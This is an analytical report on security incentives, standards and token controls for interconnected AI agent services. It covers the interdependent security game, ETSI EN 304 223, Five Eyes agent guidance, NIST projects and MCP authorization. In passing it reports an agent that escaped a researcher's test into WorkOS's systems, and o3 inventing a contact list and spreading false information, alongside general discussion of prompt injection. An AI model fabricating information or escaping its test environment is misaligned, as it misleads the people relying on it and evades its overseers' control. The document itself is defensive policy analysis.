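Even if Fernhill could read every log and knew every risk, it might still decide that protection was a waste of money. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) explain why in *Interdependent Security*, using a model of airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 had travelled from Malta through Frankfurt before reaching the plane in London.

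The same reasoning applies to two companies with connected systems. Each can pay c for protection that rules out a direct breach. Without it, the company suffers a direct breach with probability p. An unprotected partner also passes on a breach with probability q, which the company's own protection doesn't prevent. A company loses L if it is breached, whether once or twice.

With L = 100, p = q = 0.2 and c = 18, a company's expected costs are as follows.

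| | Partner protects itself | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company protects itself | c = 18 | c + qL = 38 |
| Company does not | pL = 20 | pL + (1−p)qL = 36 |

The term (1−p) is there because a breach from the partner adds a loss only if the company has not already suffered a direct one.

If the partner protects itself, protection is worth buying when c is below pL, which is 20 here. If the partner does not, the company compares its expected cost with protection, c + qL, to its expected cost without it, pL + (1−p)qL. Subtracting qL from both gives c < pL − pqL, or c < p(1−q)L, so the threshold falls to 16. It is lower because protection helps only if no breach arrives from the partner, which has probability 1−q.

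Protection that costs 18 falls between the two thresholds, so there are two stable outcomes. If both companies protect themselves, each pays 18, and a company that stopped would expect to lose 20. If neither does, each expects to lose 36, and a company that protected itself alone would expect a total cost of 38. Each would save 18 if both started protecting themselves, but neither has a reason to go first.

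An organisation's incentive to buy protection weakens as the network grows. If it has m unprotected partners, and each independently passes on a breach with probability q, the chance that none does is (1−q)^m. Protection is then worth buying only if c < p(1−q)^m L, where c is the cost of protection, p is the probability of a direct breach without it, and L is the loss from a breach.

| Unprotected partners | Highest cost worth paying |
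|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 5.2 |
| 9 | 2.7 |

In a group of ten unprotected companies, each expects to lose about 89. All ten would be far better off if each spent 18 on protection, but no company acting alone would spend even 3.

This steep fall occurs in what Kunreuther and Heal call the computer security version of the game, in which one infected machine can infect all the others. In the airline version, a bag can blow up only one plane, so the risk from each airline is divided among the rest. With the same numbers and nine unprotected airlines, the threshold is still about 16.3. A company that sends a little data to one partner is closer to the airline version, while a supplier that stores tokens for hundreds of customers is closer to the computer version, because an intruder can copy all the tokens at once.

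### How far the game fits connected services

The game assumes that the companies are identical, make a single all-or-nothing decision, know the probabilities and care only about expected costs. Real companies differ in all these respects, and no one has measured q for AI-enabled services, so the game cannot show how much Fernhill should spend.

The most important assumption is that a company's protection does not stop breaches that come through its partners. This was nearly true of the airlines, which did not have time to check transferred bags, though Kunreuther and Heal mention in a footnote that El Al checked them anyway. Fernhill can do something similar by narrowing what the connector's token permits or by limiting refunds. In the two-company example, a measure that blocked both direct breaches and breaches from the partner would be worth 20 to a company with a protected partner and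 36 to one with an unprotected partner, so having an unprotected partner would be a reason to buy protection.

Kunreuther and Heal find a similar pattern in vaccination, where people gain most from a vaccine when few others have had it. The game is therefore a strong argument for common rules on measures that protect a company's own systems, such as safe storage of tokens and control over who can publish code. It is a weaker argument for common rules on limiting what partners can do, since Fernhill already has good reasons to limit them. But Fernhill cannot screen everything, because its assistant has to read the parcel tracker's answers to use them.

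The probabilities in the game are also fixed, whereas attackers look for easy targets. A visible burglar alarm may send a burglar next door, which gives the neighbours a stronger reason to buy alarms too. If intruders behave the same way, protection could spread faster than the game implies, but it would do so by raising the risk for companies that were not yet protected.

Real companies also have to guess whether their partners are protected. In *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007) studied people who played such games repeatedly. Whether they invested depended partly on whether losses were random, and even more on whether they could learn their counterpart's choice. Fernhill can seldom learn this about its direct suppliers, let alone the logging firm, which makes the incentive problem harder to solve.

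### What the game implies for a common minimum

When protection costs 18 in the two-company example, a shared rule needs little policing, because each company is willing to protect itself if the other does, and neither gains by stopping once both have. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* makes the same point about an apartment block, where nobody has a reason to remove the sprinklers once every flat has them.

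If protection cost 25, the companies would need much firmer enforcement. Each would still be better off if both paid 25 than if neither did and each expected to lose 36. But a company whose partner is protected expects to lose only 20 without protection of its own, so each would prefer to let the other pay. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to comply is unlikely to hold without inspections or penalties.

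The cost of a requirement also affects how many companies a rule has to cover. Suppose protection costs 10 and a group of ten companies starts with none. If a rule binds any six of them, each of the other four has at most three unprotected partners and will also buy protection, because the cost is below the threshold of 10.2. At a cost of 18, a rule that binds eight companies may leave the last two unprotected, because each still has the other as an unprotected partner. The eight would also prefer to drop out. Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, describes this as a critical-mass game, in which everyone else joins once enough participants have committed.

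There is a good case for starting with cheap requirements, since these can spread from a core of companies to the rest. A more expensive requirement has to cover almost every company or carry a heavy penalty. If no other company protects itself, the fine needed to make one company spend 18 on protection would have to exceed 2 in a network of two companies and about 15.3 in a network of ten.

### Could platforms, buyers and insurers do the job?

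A trade association or a large platform can also coordinate companies without a public standard. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could have required every member to screen its bags and to refuse transfers from any airline that did not. A large platform can do much the same by disconnecting apps that break its rules. It can act without waiting for legislation and change a rule as soon as attackers change their methods.

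This approach has theoretical support. The original game assumes identical companies. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) let the companies differ and work out when a change by some causes the rest to follow. They also show, in a more general version of the model, that the smallest group able to get everyone to adopt protection is the cheapest to persuade. A dominant platform might be such a group by itself.

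In a network of nine small companies and one platform, with p = 0.2, L = 100 and c = 18 as before, a breach at the unprotected platform reaches each small company half the time, while a breach at one small company reaches another only 1% of the time. If no one is protected, protection is worth 9.2 to a small company. Once the platform is secure, it is worth about 18.5, which is more than the cost of 18, so every small company will pay for it whatever the others do. But if breaches pass between small companies 10% of the time, protection is worth only 8.6 to each of them even when the platform is secure. Securing the platform therefore leads the small companies to protect themselves only if most of the risk comes through the platform.

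Platforms have sometimes used their power well. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. This cut a dangerous connection for hundreds of companies without their having to act. Payment networks are setting rules for agents in advance. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a system in Australia that lets cardholders at two large banks authorise an agent to buy things. The merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase.

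The Drift case also shows the limits of a platform's power. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the intruder had stolen tokens for hundreds of other online services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, and Salesforce could do nothing about those. Google disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace only after confirming the theft of email tokens, 19 days after the intruder had used some of them. Each platform cut off access to its own service when it learned of the problem, and the intruder could try the others in the meantime.

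An operator can likewise ban a misbehaving agent only from its own platform. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person contact list. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The operator banned o3 after it had spread false information for months, but the ban applied only in the Village. Platform operators may also hesitate to exclude anyone, because a platform becomes more useful to customers as more apps connect to it.

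Large buyers can make demands that Fernhill cannot. In April 2025, four months before the Drift theft, JPMorganChase's head of information security asked the bank's software suppliers to put security ahead of new features and to build it in or turn it on by default (Opet, 2025, *An open letter to third-party suppliers*). But Opet also observed that suppliers often offer software only as an online service they run themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *JPMorgan CISO Urges SaaS Security Reset* lists the resulting dependence on a few suppliers among Opet's main concerns. Even one of the largest banks in the world cannot easily threaten to leave a supplier if it has no alternative. Its contracts also bind only its direct suppliers, not a firm like the connector's logging service, which would be at least one step further away.

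In 2015, the chair of a US Senate subcommittee, quoted in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy (2017)*, suggested that insurers could improve security by tying cover or lower premiums to better practices. An insurer that covers many connected companies has a strong reason to do this. In the two-company game, protection costs each company 18. An insurer covering both can require both to protect themselves and take 20 off each premium, which more than covers that cost. If the companies have separate insurers and one company is unprotected, the other's insurer can justify a discount of only 16, so the company it insures would have to pay the remaining 2 itself.

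Insurers usually pay for their own client's losses regardless of who caused them. Kunreuther and Heal say this is partly because the cause is hard to establish. In theory, a rule that made companies pay for the breaches they pass on would make a company willing to spend up to (p+q)L on protection, or 40 in the example. But the cause would still be hard to establish. Investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Pan Am bomb to a particular bag, and companies whose logs cannot be matched may never trace a stolen token. In an early version of their paper, Kunreuther and Heal concluded that insurance and liability "will not necessarily lead to an efficient outcome".

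A private organisation can sometimes provide a security service to almost everyone. Let's Encrypt helped make encrypted web connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates that let browsers check a website's identity. No equivalent exists for AI agents. Companies that host agents can issue identities to them, but have no commercial reason to do the same for agents that people run on their own machines. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to issue these identities, but none has taken this on.

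## What do today's common security standards require?

No platform, buyer or insurer covers the whole network, so security depends heavily on the rules that companies accept in advance. The main shared documents are a European standard for AI systems, joint guidance on AI agents from the cyber security agencies of five countries, and several projects at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The European standard sets firm requirements, but they never mention agents or the credentials that agents carry. The joint guidance covers both in detail, but only as advice. NIST is planning security controls for agents, but its project page listed no draft in late October 2026.

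### The European baseline

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) grew out of a voluntary UK government code of practice. ETSI first published it as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it in December as a European Standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards.

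In an ETSI document, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A company that claims conformance has to meet the requirements that apply to it but does not have to follow the recommendations. Claiming conformance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The standard has 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. The principles include 72 numbered provisions, of which 45 contain only requirements, 23 only recommendations, and four both.

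| Principle | Only "shall" | Only "should" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Design for security | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
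| 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10. Communicate with users | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 11. Maintain updates and patches | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The count is only a rough guide, because a staff newsletter counts as much as a limit on permissions, but it does show that ETSI is much firmer about the supply chain than about monitoring. A company that runs an AI system has to log what the system and its users do (5.4.2-1), but ETSI only recommends that it analyse the logs (5.4.2-2). A company could therefore conform to the standard without reading logs that contain evidence of an intrusion.

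Most provisions apply to one or more of three roles. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system, System Operators deploy one in their own infrastructure, and Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data that the model or system uses. Fernhill is both a Developer and a System Operator because it built its assistant and runs it. The connector company and the parcel tracker also have roles because they rent a model for their own services. The logging firm has no role unless it also uses AI, although an intruder there could read Fernhill's customer records.

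ETSI also excludes academics who create and test AI systems only for research. This exclusion might have covered the agent that escaped from a researcher's test and entered WorkOS's systems, depending on whether the researcher counts as an academic.

### Permissions at other services

Provision 5.1.2-6 comes closest to addressing trust dependencies. If an AI system will interact with other systems or data sources, inside or outside the company, the provision requires Developers and System Operators to assess the risk of the AI system's permissions on them and grant only those "required for functionality".

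For Fernhill, it would rule out giving the assistant the right to delete customer records, since the assistant only looks up orders and refunds small sums. But a product's designers decide what its functions are, so a company that sells an assistant for every office task can argue that the assistant needs access to every office application. Fernhill also depends on the database company to offer narrow permissions. If the consent screen offers only access to all records, Fernhill can accept that or do without the connector, and no provision explicitly requires the database company to offer anything narrower.

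The provision doesn't limit how long a permission lasts, either. Companies must review their risks when they add or change a setting (5.1.3-1.1), but a token that nobody touches for two years would not trigger a review. When a company retires an AI system, it must securely delete the relevant data and configuration details (5.5.1-2). Fernhill could do that on its own machines, and the token it had granted would still work at the database company. The words "token" and "credential" do not appear in any of the 72 provisions.

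Outside content can also influence how the assistant uses its permissions. ETSI requires AI systems to be able to "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure" (5.1.2-2). This requirement may be impossible to meet literally for prompt injection, which David C thinks developers may never eliminate. The standard allows for this elsewhere by acknowledging that AI systems will remain riskier even after companies apply controls, and by requiring Developers to tell System Operators about threats they cannot resolve (5.1.3-2). System Operators then have to tell End-users, so Fernhill would have to warn people shopping for bicycle parts that hidden text could mislead its assistant.

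### Suppliers and components

ETSI requires a company that chooses an outside provider to carry out a "due diligence assessment", but only recommends making sure the provider follows the standard (5.1.2-7). Fernhill could therefore examine the connector company, find that it ignores the standard and sign the contract anyway.

If ETSI had required adherence, Fernhill could use the connector company only if it conformed, and the connector company would have to demand the same of the logging firm. Because ETSI only recommends adherence, a company can still use a supplier that refuses, and the demand may go no further. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that companies get assurance that outside parties can handle the AI risks those parties are responsible for (5.1.3-3) and write contracts with cloud providers that support compliance (5.2.2-6).

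The weaker wording makes sense because Fernhill cannot audit a model provider thousands of times its size, and a strict rule might leave it with no model to rent. Much of the standard would also be irrelevant to a logging firm that uses no AI, since many provisions concern training data and models. A compromise would be to require each supplier to state in writing which provisions it meets, so that Fernhill would at least know whether its partners were protected.

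ETSI also requires an inventory of assets, including their "interdependencies/connectivity" (5.2.1-1). Fernhill's inventory would include the connector company, and the connector company's inventory would include the logging firm. If every company complied, most of the connections in the network would appear in some company's inventory. But no provision requires companies to share their inventories, so Fernhill wouldn't find out about the logging firm.

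Under rule 5.2.3-2, a System Operator may use poorly documented or poorly secured components if it can justify the choice in writing. ETSI gives the lack of any other supplier as an example of an acceptable reason. The operator must also assess the risk, add controls to reduce it and share the documentation with End-users in an accessible way. Requiring a written justification may discourage careless choices, but it gives little protection where a few suppliers dominate a market. Such dominance was one of Opet's complaints on behalf of JPMorganChase.

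Developers that supply model components to others must publish cryptographic hashes, which recipients can use to check the files (5.2.4-1.2). No provision explicitly requires recipients to do this check, although companies must have some process to "authenticate" their assets. The Coalition for Secure AI's advice to check the hash fills that gap. The rule has no effect on models Fernhill rents, because Fernhill never receives the files. Hashes also would not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, even if the rule had covered ordinary software packages. The attacker used the company's own release process, which could have published a matching hash for the malicious version.

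One provision could weaken many of the others. System Operators choose controls for the risks they find, based on considerations that include cost and "their corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3). This is sensible for risks to the company itself but, as in Kunreuther and Heal's game, it leaves out the losses that a company passes on to others. A common minimum is supposed to correct for that, but it cannot where each company sets the level by its own risk tolerance.

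### Advice on agents from five countries

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts issued guidance that focuses on AI agents. It sorts the agents' risks into five categories and gives a hypothetical scenario for each.

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access. The procurement agent whose powers an attacker inherits through a minor tool is the example here.
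- Design and configuration risks come from poor choices during set-up. A company gives a customer-support agent an outside scheduling component without properly reviewing its access. An attacker who takes over the component uses permissions that the agent checked long ago, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner did not intend. An employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.
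- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. Agents that keep handing each other vague tasks overload the system and start to accept false outputs, and one of them then picks a malicious tool.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents contribute to a mistake, such as a wrongly approved payment, and nobody can work out which one caused it.

The company in the procurement scenario made three mistakes. It gave the agent too much access, evaluated the agent's permissions only at deployment, and let other agents trust whatever that agent produced. ETSI's provision on permissions addresses the first. The joint guidance has advice on all three, since it also recommends verifying an agent's identity and authority for every request and validating what agents produce.

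The guidance is much more specific than ETSI's on credentials. It recommends replacing long-lived secrets with ones that expire when a job is done, and withdrawing elevated rights as soon as an agent has finished with them. It also says companies should keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any agent not on it. Agents should use only approved versions of approved tools, and should not be able to change their own privileges.

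Some of this advice would have been hard to apply in the cases from 2025 and 2026. The agencies recommend checking that outside components come from trusted sources and are up to date. But LiteLLM's malicious releases came from a trusted source, and the companies that updated quickly were the ones that installed them. Approving particular versions works better against this kind of attack, provided that someone examines each new version first.

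The agencies' broadest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or whether the organisation could drop the task. On a strict reading, Fernhill's assistant breaks the first recommendation, because it reads customers' records and pays out money.

The guidance leaves organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and sets no threshold for low risk. It also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, with agreement from several agents and a person, and notes that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence. Its conclusion advises "beginning with" low-risk tasks, which is weaker than advising organisations to use agents only for those tasks. The agencies probably expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than the guidance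 recommends.

This guidance is not binding. A disclaimer describes it as general material that readers should not rely on in particular circumstances, and the agencies call the relevant standards immature. The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing security programmes, because AI systems run on ordinary computers and networks. The supplier breaches support that approach, since few of them involved a model failing.

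### NIST's projects as of December 2026

NIST publishes some of the world's most widely used security documents, but its work on agents is at an early stage. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so several of the projects have new names.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the broadest effort, the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: helping industry write standards, supporting open protocols for agents, and researching how agents can prove their identity. NIST intends to produce "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry's standards. The initiative had no requirements of its own when it began in February 2026 with requests for comments and plans for listening sessions.

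NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the project most likely to produce detailed controls. It adapts SP 800-53, an existing catalogue of security measures for information systems. An overlay selects the measures that suit a particular situation and adds instructions for applying them. The project proposes five uses, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together.

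In January, NIST (2026) published a schedule for the overlays that put the one on agents last. Public drafts of an introduction and an overlay for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down, were due by the end of June. The whole series would be final in 2027, "pending available resources". The schedule had already slipped, as NIST had earlier aimed to issue the first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. The project's page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still had only the January outline for download and listed no draft on agents.

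In the overlay outline, NIST takes a measure such as least privilege (giving each user or program only the access it needs) and explains how to apply it to models and the automated processes around them. Measures under consideration for the predictive overlay include tracking where components came from, checking that they are authentic and controlling exchanges of information with other systems. The outline covers two example uses, predictive maintenance and screening job applicants, each with a model the company runs itself and one that another company hosts.

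The overlays will assume that an organisation already has a security programme and has applied NIST's standard set of measures for systems of moderate importance. A bank or government department probably meets both conditions, but Fernhill probably doesn't. NIST also states that the overlays are voluntary.

A third project, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (preliminary draft, December 2025), applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers the protection of AI systems and the use of AI in security work. NIST planned to release a full public draft in 2026 and held three online working sessions on the text in April and May, but in mid-November its page for the profile still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

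The fourth project, on agent identity, is the most directly relevant to tokens and permissions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations should identify agents, limit their powers and keep reliable records of what they do. Many of their questions concern problems that the supplier breaches had already exposed. The questions include how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys, how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection.

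Booth and colleagues limit the first stage to agents that companies use internally, for office work, security and software development. They leave out "external agents from untrusted sources", though later stages may cover public-facing agents and those that individuals use. The first stage would therefore not cover the customer's personal agent that appears in Fernhill's chat window. The main product would be a voluntary practice guide based on examples built in NIST's laboratories.

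The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In mid-November, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still described the project as "potential". NIST had released a summary of the comments and was accepting further feedback with no deadline.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August and based partly on the responses, warns against habits such as sharing passwords with agents, giving them long-lived keys and asking people to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests. It argues that companies can issue short-lived, narrowly limited credentials with existing standards. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October as the second article in the series.

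Readers of NIST's August article disagreed about whether existing identity standards are a sufficient foundation. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company working on an alternative, wrote that an agent inherits all the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those in its staff, machines and key storage. When agents from several organisations work together, each organisation's users are exposed to the weaknesses of all of them, and the protocol that checks an agent's identity does not show those weaknesses. Hushmesh has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the description fits the Composio breach, in which checking that a token was valid could not show whether the company storing it was secure. NIST says existing standards will need to evolve but are the right place to start. The two views are compatible in the short term, because short-lived tokens would reduce the damage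 from a theft whether or not a better system later replaces the current one.

Most recently, on 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce their effects, with a new index for attacks on agents. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft gives other standards a shared vocabulary but does not require companies to do anything.

### What the documents cover

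Some better-known documents add little to these requirements. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, publishes a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications, which the Australian Signals Directorate includes in its further reading. The list can help a company decide what to test, but it contains no requirements to conform to. ISO/IEC 27001 does contain requirements, but they cover how an organisation manages information security as a whole. ETSI cites it as useful background that is "not required for conformance", so a company can meet ETSI's AI standard without meeting ISO/IEC 27001.

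The next table compares the European standard, the joint guidance and NIST's work on agent identity, meaning the February paper and the August article.

| Subject | ETSI | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST on agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions at other services | Required | Advised | Advised |
| Credentials that expire quickly | No provision | Advised | Advised |
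| Withdrawing access after use | No explicit provision | Advised | Open question |
| Checking direct suppliers | Required | Advised | Not covered |
| Making suppliers follow the same rules | Advised | Not covered | Not covered |
| Malicious instructions in outside content | Required in general terms | Advised, with specific measures | Open question |
| Unknown agents from outside | No provision | Advised to refuse them access | Outside the first stage |
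| Helping others after an incident | Advised | Advised to share intelligence with trusted partners | Not covered |

Two of the eight subjects have a specific requirement, and a company can meet both requirements alone. Where the parties would have to act together, the documents contain only advice or no guidance. One reason is that joint action is harder to check. An assessor can ask Fernhill for its risk assessments, but would need access to Fernhill's supplier to find out whether it follows the same rules. Another reason is that the agencies and standards bodies wrote the documents for individual organisations.

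The joint guidance recommends asking for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, when buying an agent. Such a list would include an open-source library several steps down the chain, but it would not normally include a logging firm to which the seller sends error reports, because the firm's service is not part of the program the customer receives.

### The documents applied to the Vercel breach

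The theft that spread from Context.ai to Vercel, and then to Vercel's customers, is a useful test of these documents because it involved an AI product, a broad permission and companies with no contract between them. ETSI had adopted its standard only about two months before the first infection, national bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it, and the joint guidance appeared after the breach came to light. Because the documents were so new, the test is whether they would have helped if everyone involved had followed them.

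Context.ai made the office suite and ran it for its users, so it would have been both a Developer and a System Operator under the ETSI standard. It would have had to evaluate its access controls and identify suitable ways to secure its data (5.2.2-1). But the standard has no rule on how to store other people's tokens, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether Context.ai's storage was adequate. The chain started with an infected computer, which is a matter for ordinary security. ETSI requires staff training on AI-related threats, but that training would not necessarily cover the risk of downloading game cheats.

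The requirement to limit permissions at other services (5.1.2-6) would also have applied to Context.ai, which would have had to show that the suite needed every permission covered by "Allow All". Because the suite's agents wrote documents and acted in users' other applications, the company could have made a case for many of those permissions, though probably not all.

Vercel's position is less clear. It had not bought the suite or built it into its systems, so it does not fit the definition of a System Operator for that product. An employee had signed up with a work account, and ETSI classes employees who use an AI system as End-users. The only requirement that makes End-users responsible is a general one to protect sensitive data (5.2.1-4). The duties to limit permissions and to investigate an outside provider fall on Developers and System Operators. Vercel therefore had no clear duty under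 the standard to stop an employee from giving an outside agent broad access to a company account, though doing so was probably the easiest way to keep the compromise from spreading.

Under a generous reading, the standard could apply to Vercel. If Vercel operated other AI systems, it would have to list its assets and their connections, and the link to Context.ai might belong on that list. But a company cannot list a connection it does not know about, and the standard does not mention tools that employees adopt without asking.

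The joint guidance would have been more useful here, because the employee's consent would have had no effect if Vercel had refused access to every agent not on an approved register. The agencies also advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. Because this is advice, Vercel could have followed it only for the agents it built. NIST's identity project might not cover this case at all in its first stage, since the suite was a consumer product that happened to be connected to a business account.

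To prepare for responding to an intrusion, the ETSI standard would have required Context.ai to have a tested incident plan (5.2.2-5) and logs to support an investigation (5.4.2-1). The standard does not specify that the plan should cover whose credentials an intruder could have reached, so a company could overlook stolen tokens, as Context.ai did at first, and still satisfy the provision.

There is also no clear duty to warn users about a theft. System Operators have to inform End-users of "security relevant updates" (5.3.1-2.2), but this provision appears among rules on guidance for using a product and probably refers to software changes. ETSI recommends helping End-users and "Affected Entities" contain an incident (5.3.1-3), and advises companies to agree the details in contracts with End-users. The recommendation does not mention System Operators, so a strict reading leaves out a business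 like Fernhill whose supplier has lost its tokens.

None of the three sets of documents covers the last step. Vercel's hosting service does not become an AI system merely because some customers run AI applications on it, so a standard for AI systems does not apply to the default setting that left customers' stored passwords and keys readable. The customers might count as Affected Entities, which ETSI defines as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems". If so, they could expect at most voluntary help from Context.ai under the standard, and Context.ai would first have to discover that they existed.

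## Which technical requirements would limit the spread?

Much of the damage at Vercel came from the employee's "Allow All" token, and a more specific standard could have required narrower permissions. But no single control covers every kind of trust dependency. Chu divides agent systems into seven layers and offers a proof that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Fernhill could check the signature on every library it installs and still miss a hidden instruction in a courier's note. A useful baseline would therefore need separate controls for credentials, for code and models, and for content, plus barriers that still work when those controls fail.

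### A separate identity for each agent

If Fernhill's assistant and its stock-ordering agent share one key, the database company cannot tell which of them read a record, and Fernhill cannot cut off one without the other. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to authenticate and authorize AI agents with existing and emerging standards. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal still open to change, written by people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. Each agent would have exactly one identifier and a private key. Its credential would link the identifier to the matching public key, so the agent could prove its identity by signing a message. Before issuing the credential, the identity system can check which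 software the agent runs and where.

The draft also forbids giving the language model any credentials. The software around the model attaches them to its requests, so a prompt injection cannot make the model reveal them. An injection can still make the model request a harmful action that the agent has permission to take. Giving each agent its own identity does little by itself to limit that damage, but Fernhill needs to do this before it can give agents different permissions.

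### Making a stolen token less useful

The simplest protection is to make access tokens expire quickly. The Drift intruder exported data over about ten days, so tokens that expired after an hour would have seriously hindered the theft. But a connector often also stores a refresh token, and a thief who takes both can keep obtaining new access tokens. Short lifetimes therefore help most when an access token leaks alone, such as in an error report.

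A token can also name the one service that may accept it. If Fernhill's assistant sends a malicious tool a token that names only that tool, the tool cannot use it at the database. This restriction would not have stopped the Drift theft, because the intruder used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce.

Binding the token to its holder would have been more useful there. The token then carries a fingerprint of the holder's public key, and the receiving service requires a signature made with the matching private key, so a copied token is useless without that key. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes one way to do this for both access and refresh tokens.

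The protection fails if the connector company stores the private key next to the token. Kasselman and colleagues suggest protecting the key with special hardware, though their draft does not require it. Even with this hardware, an intruder on the company's servers could send requests through them, but would lose access once removed.

### One delegation from a customer to a tool

Suppose a signed-in customer asks why order 1182 is late. Fernhill's assistant passes the question to a delivery agent, which uses the parcel tracker's tool. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the token at each step, because if the assistant handed over its own token, every program in the chain would have the assistant's full powers.

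1. The customer signs in. Fernhill's authorisation server gives the assistant a token that names the customer as the person it acts for. It covers the customer's orders and refunds of up to £20.
2. The assistant presents this token to the server and asks for a narrower one for the delivery agent. The new token covers only order 1182 and allows no refunds.
3. The parcel tracker has its own authorisation server. Fernhill's server issues a signed grant, which the delivery agent exchanges there for a token that the tracker will accept.
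4. The tracker checks the token and looks up the parcel. If it has to ask the courier, it obtains another token instead of forwarding the one it received.

| Holder | Service that accepts the token | What it allows | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Fernhill's order service | Reading the customer's orders, refunds up to £20 | 10 minutes |
| Delivery agent | Fernhill's order service | Reading order 1182 | 5 minutes |
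| Delivery agent | Parcel tracker | Seeing the delivery status of order 1182 | 1 minute |
| Parcel tracker | Courier | Seeing the delivery status of order 1182 | 1 minute |

When a program requests permissions for the next program in a chain, the next program receives only those that the first already holds. No step can therefore add a permission, however long the chain becomes. This works only if each authorisation server refuses to issue more permissions than the token presented to it allows.

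Fernhill can also use transaction tokens inside its own systems. These tokens fix details such as the amount of a refund, so a thief who changed £5 to £50 would make the token invalid. Kasselman and colleagues recommend them partly because attackers may find ordinary access tokens in log files or crash dumps, which is how an intruder at the connector's logging firm would get them. They also advise logging an identifier or hash of each token instead of the token itself.

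Deciding which permissions to request is the hardest part. The draft does not cover how an agent should turn a task described in ordinary language into a list of permissions. If the assistant's model makes the list after reading hostile text, it may request everything its token allows. The permissions also don't stop a customer from tricking the assistant into giving an undeserved £20 refund, because that refund falls within them. The exchanges add delay.

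### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, includes some of these controls. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, but a server that supports it over the web "should" follow the specification. Under the specification, the client must name the server it wants a token for and send the token with every request. The server must reject tokens meant for any other server.

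A server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. Suppose the connector runs an MCP server and forwards the assistant's token to the database. The database's log might then show the assistant as the source of requests that came through the connector, and a thief with a stolen token could use the connector to extract data. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists both problems. The ban requires the connector to get its own database token, which the database company can limit or cancel separately.

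The rules are weaker on token theft. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) only recommends short-lived access tokens. It requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for "public" clients, such as apps on people's own computers, but a connector on a company's servers is usually not a public client. The specification uses bearer tokens and does not require binding them to the client they were issued to.

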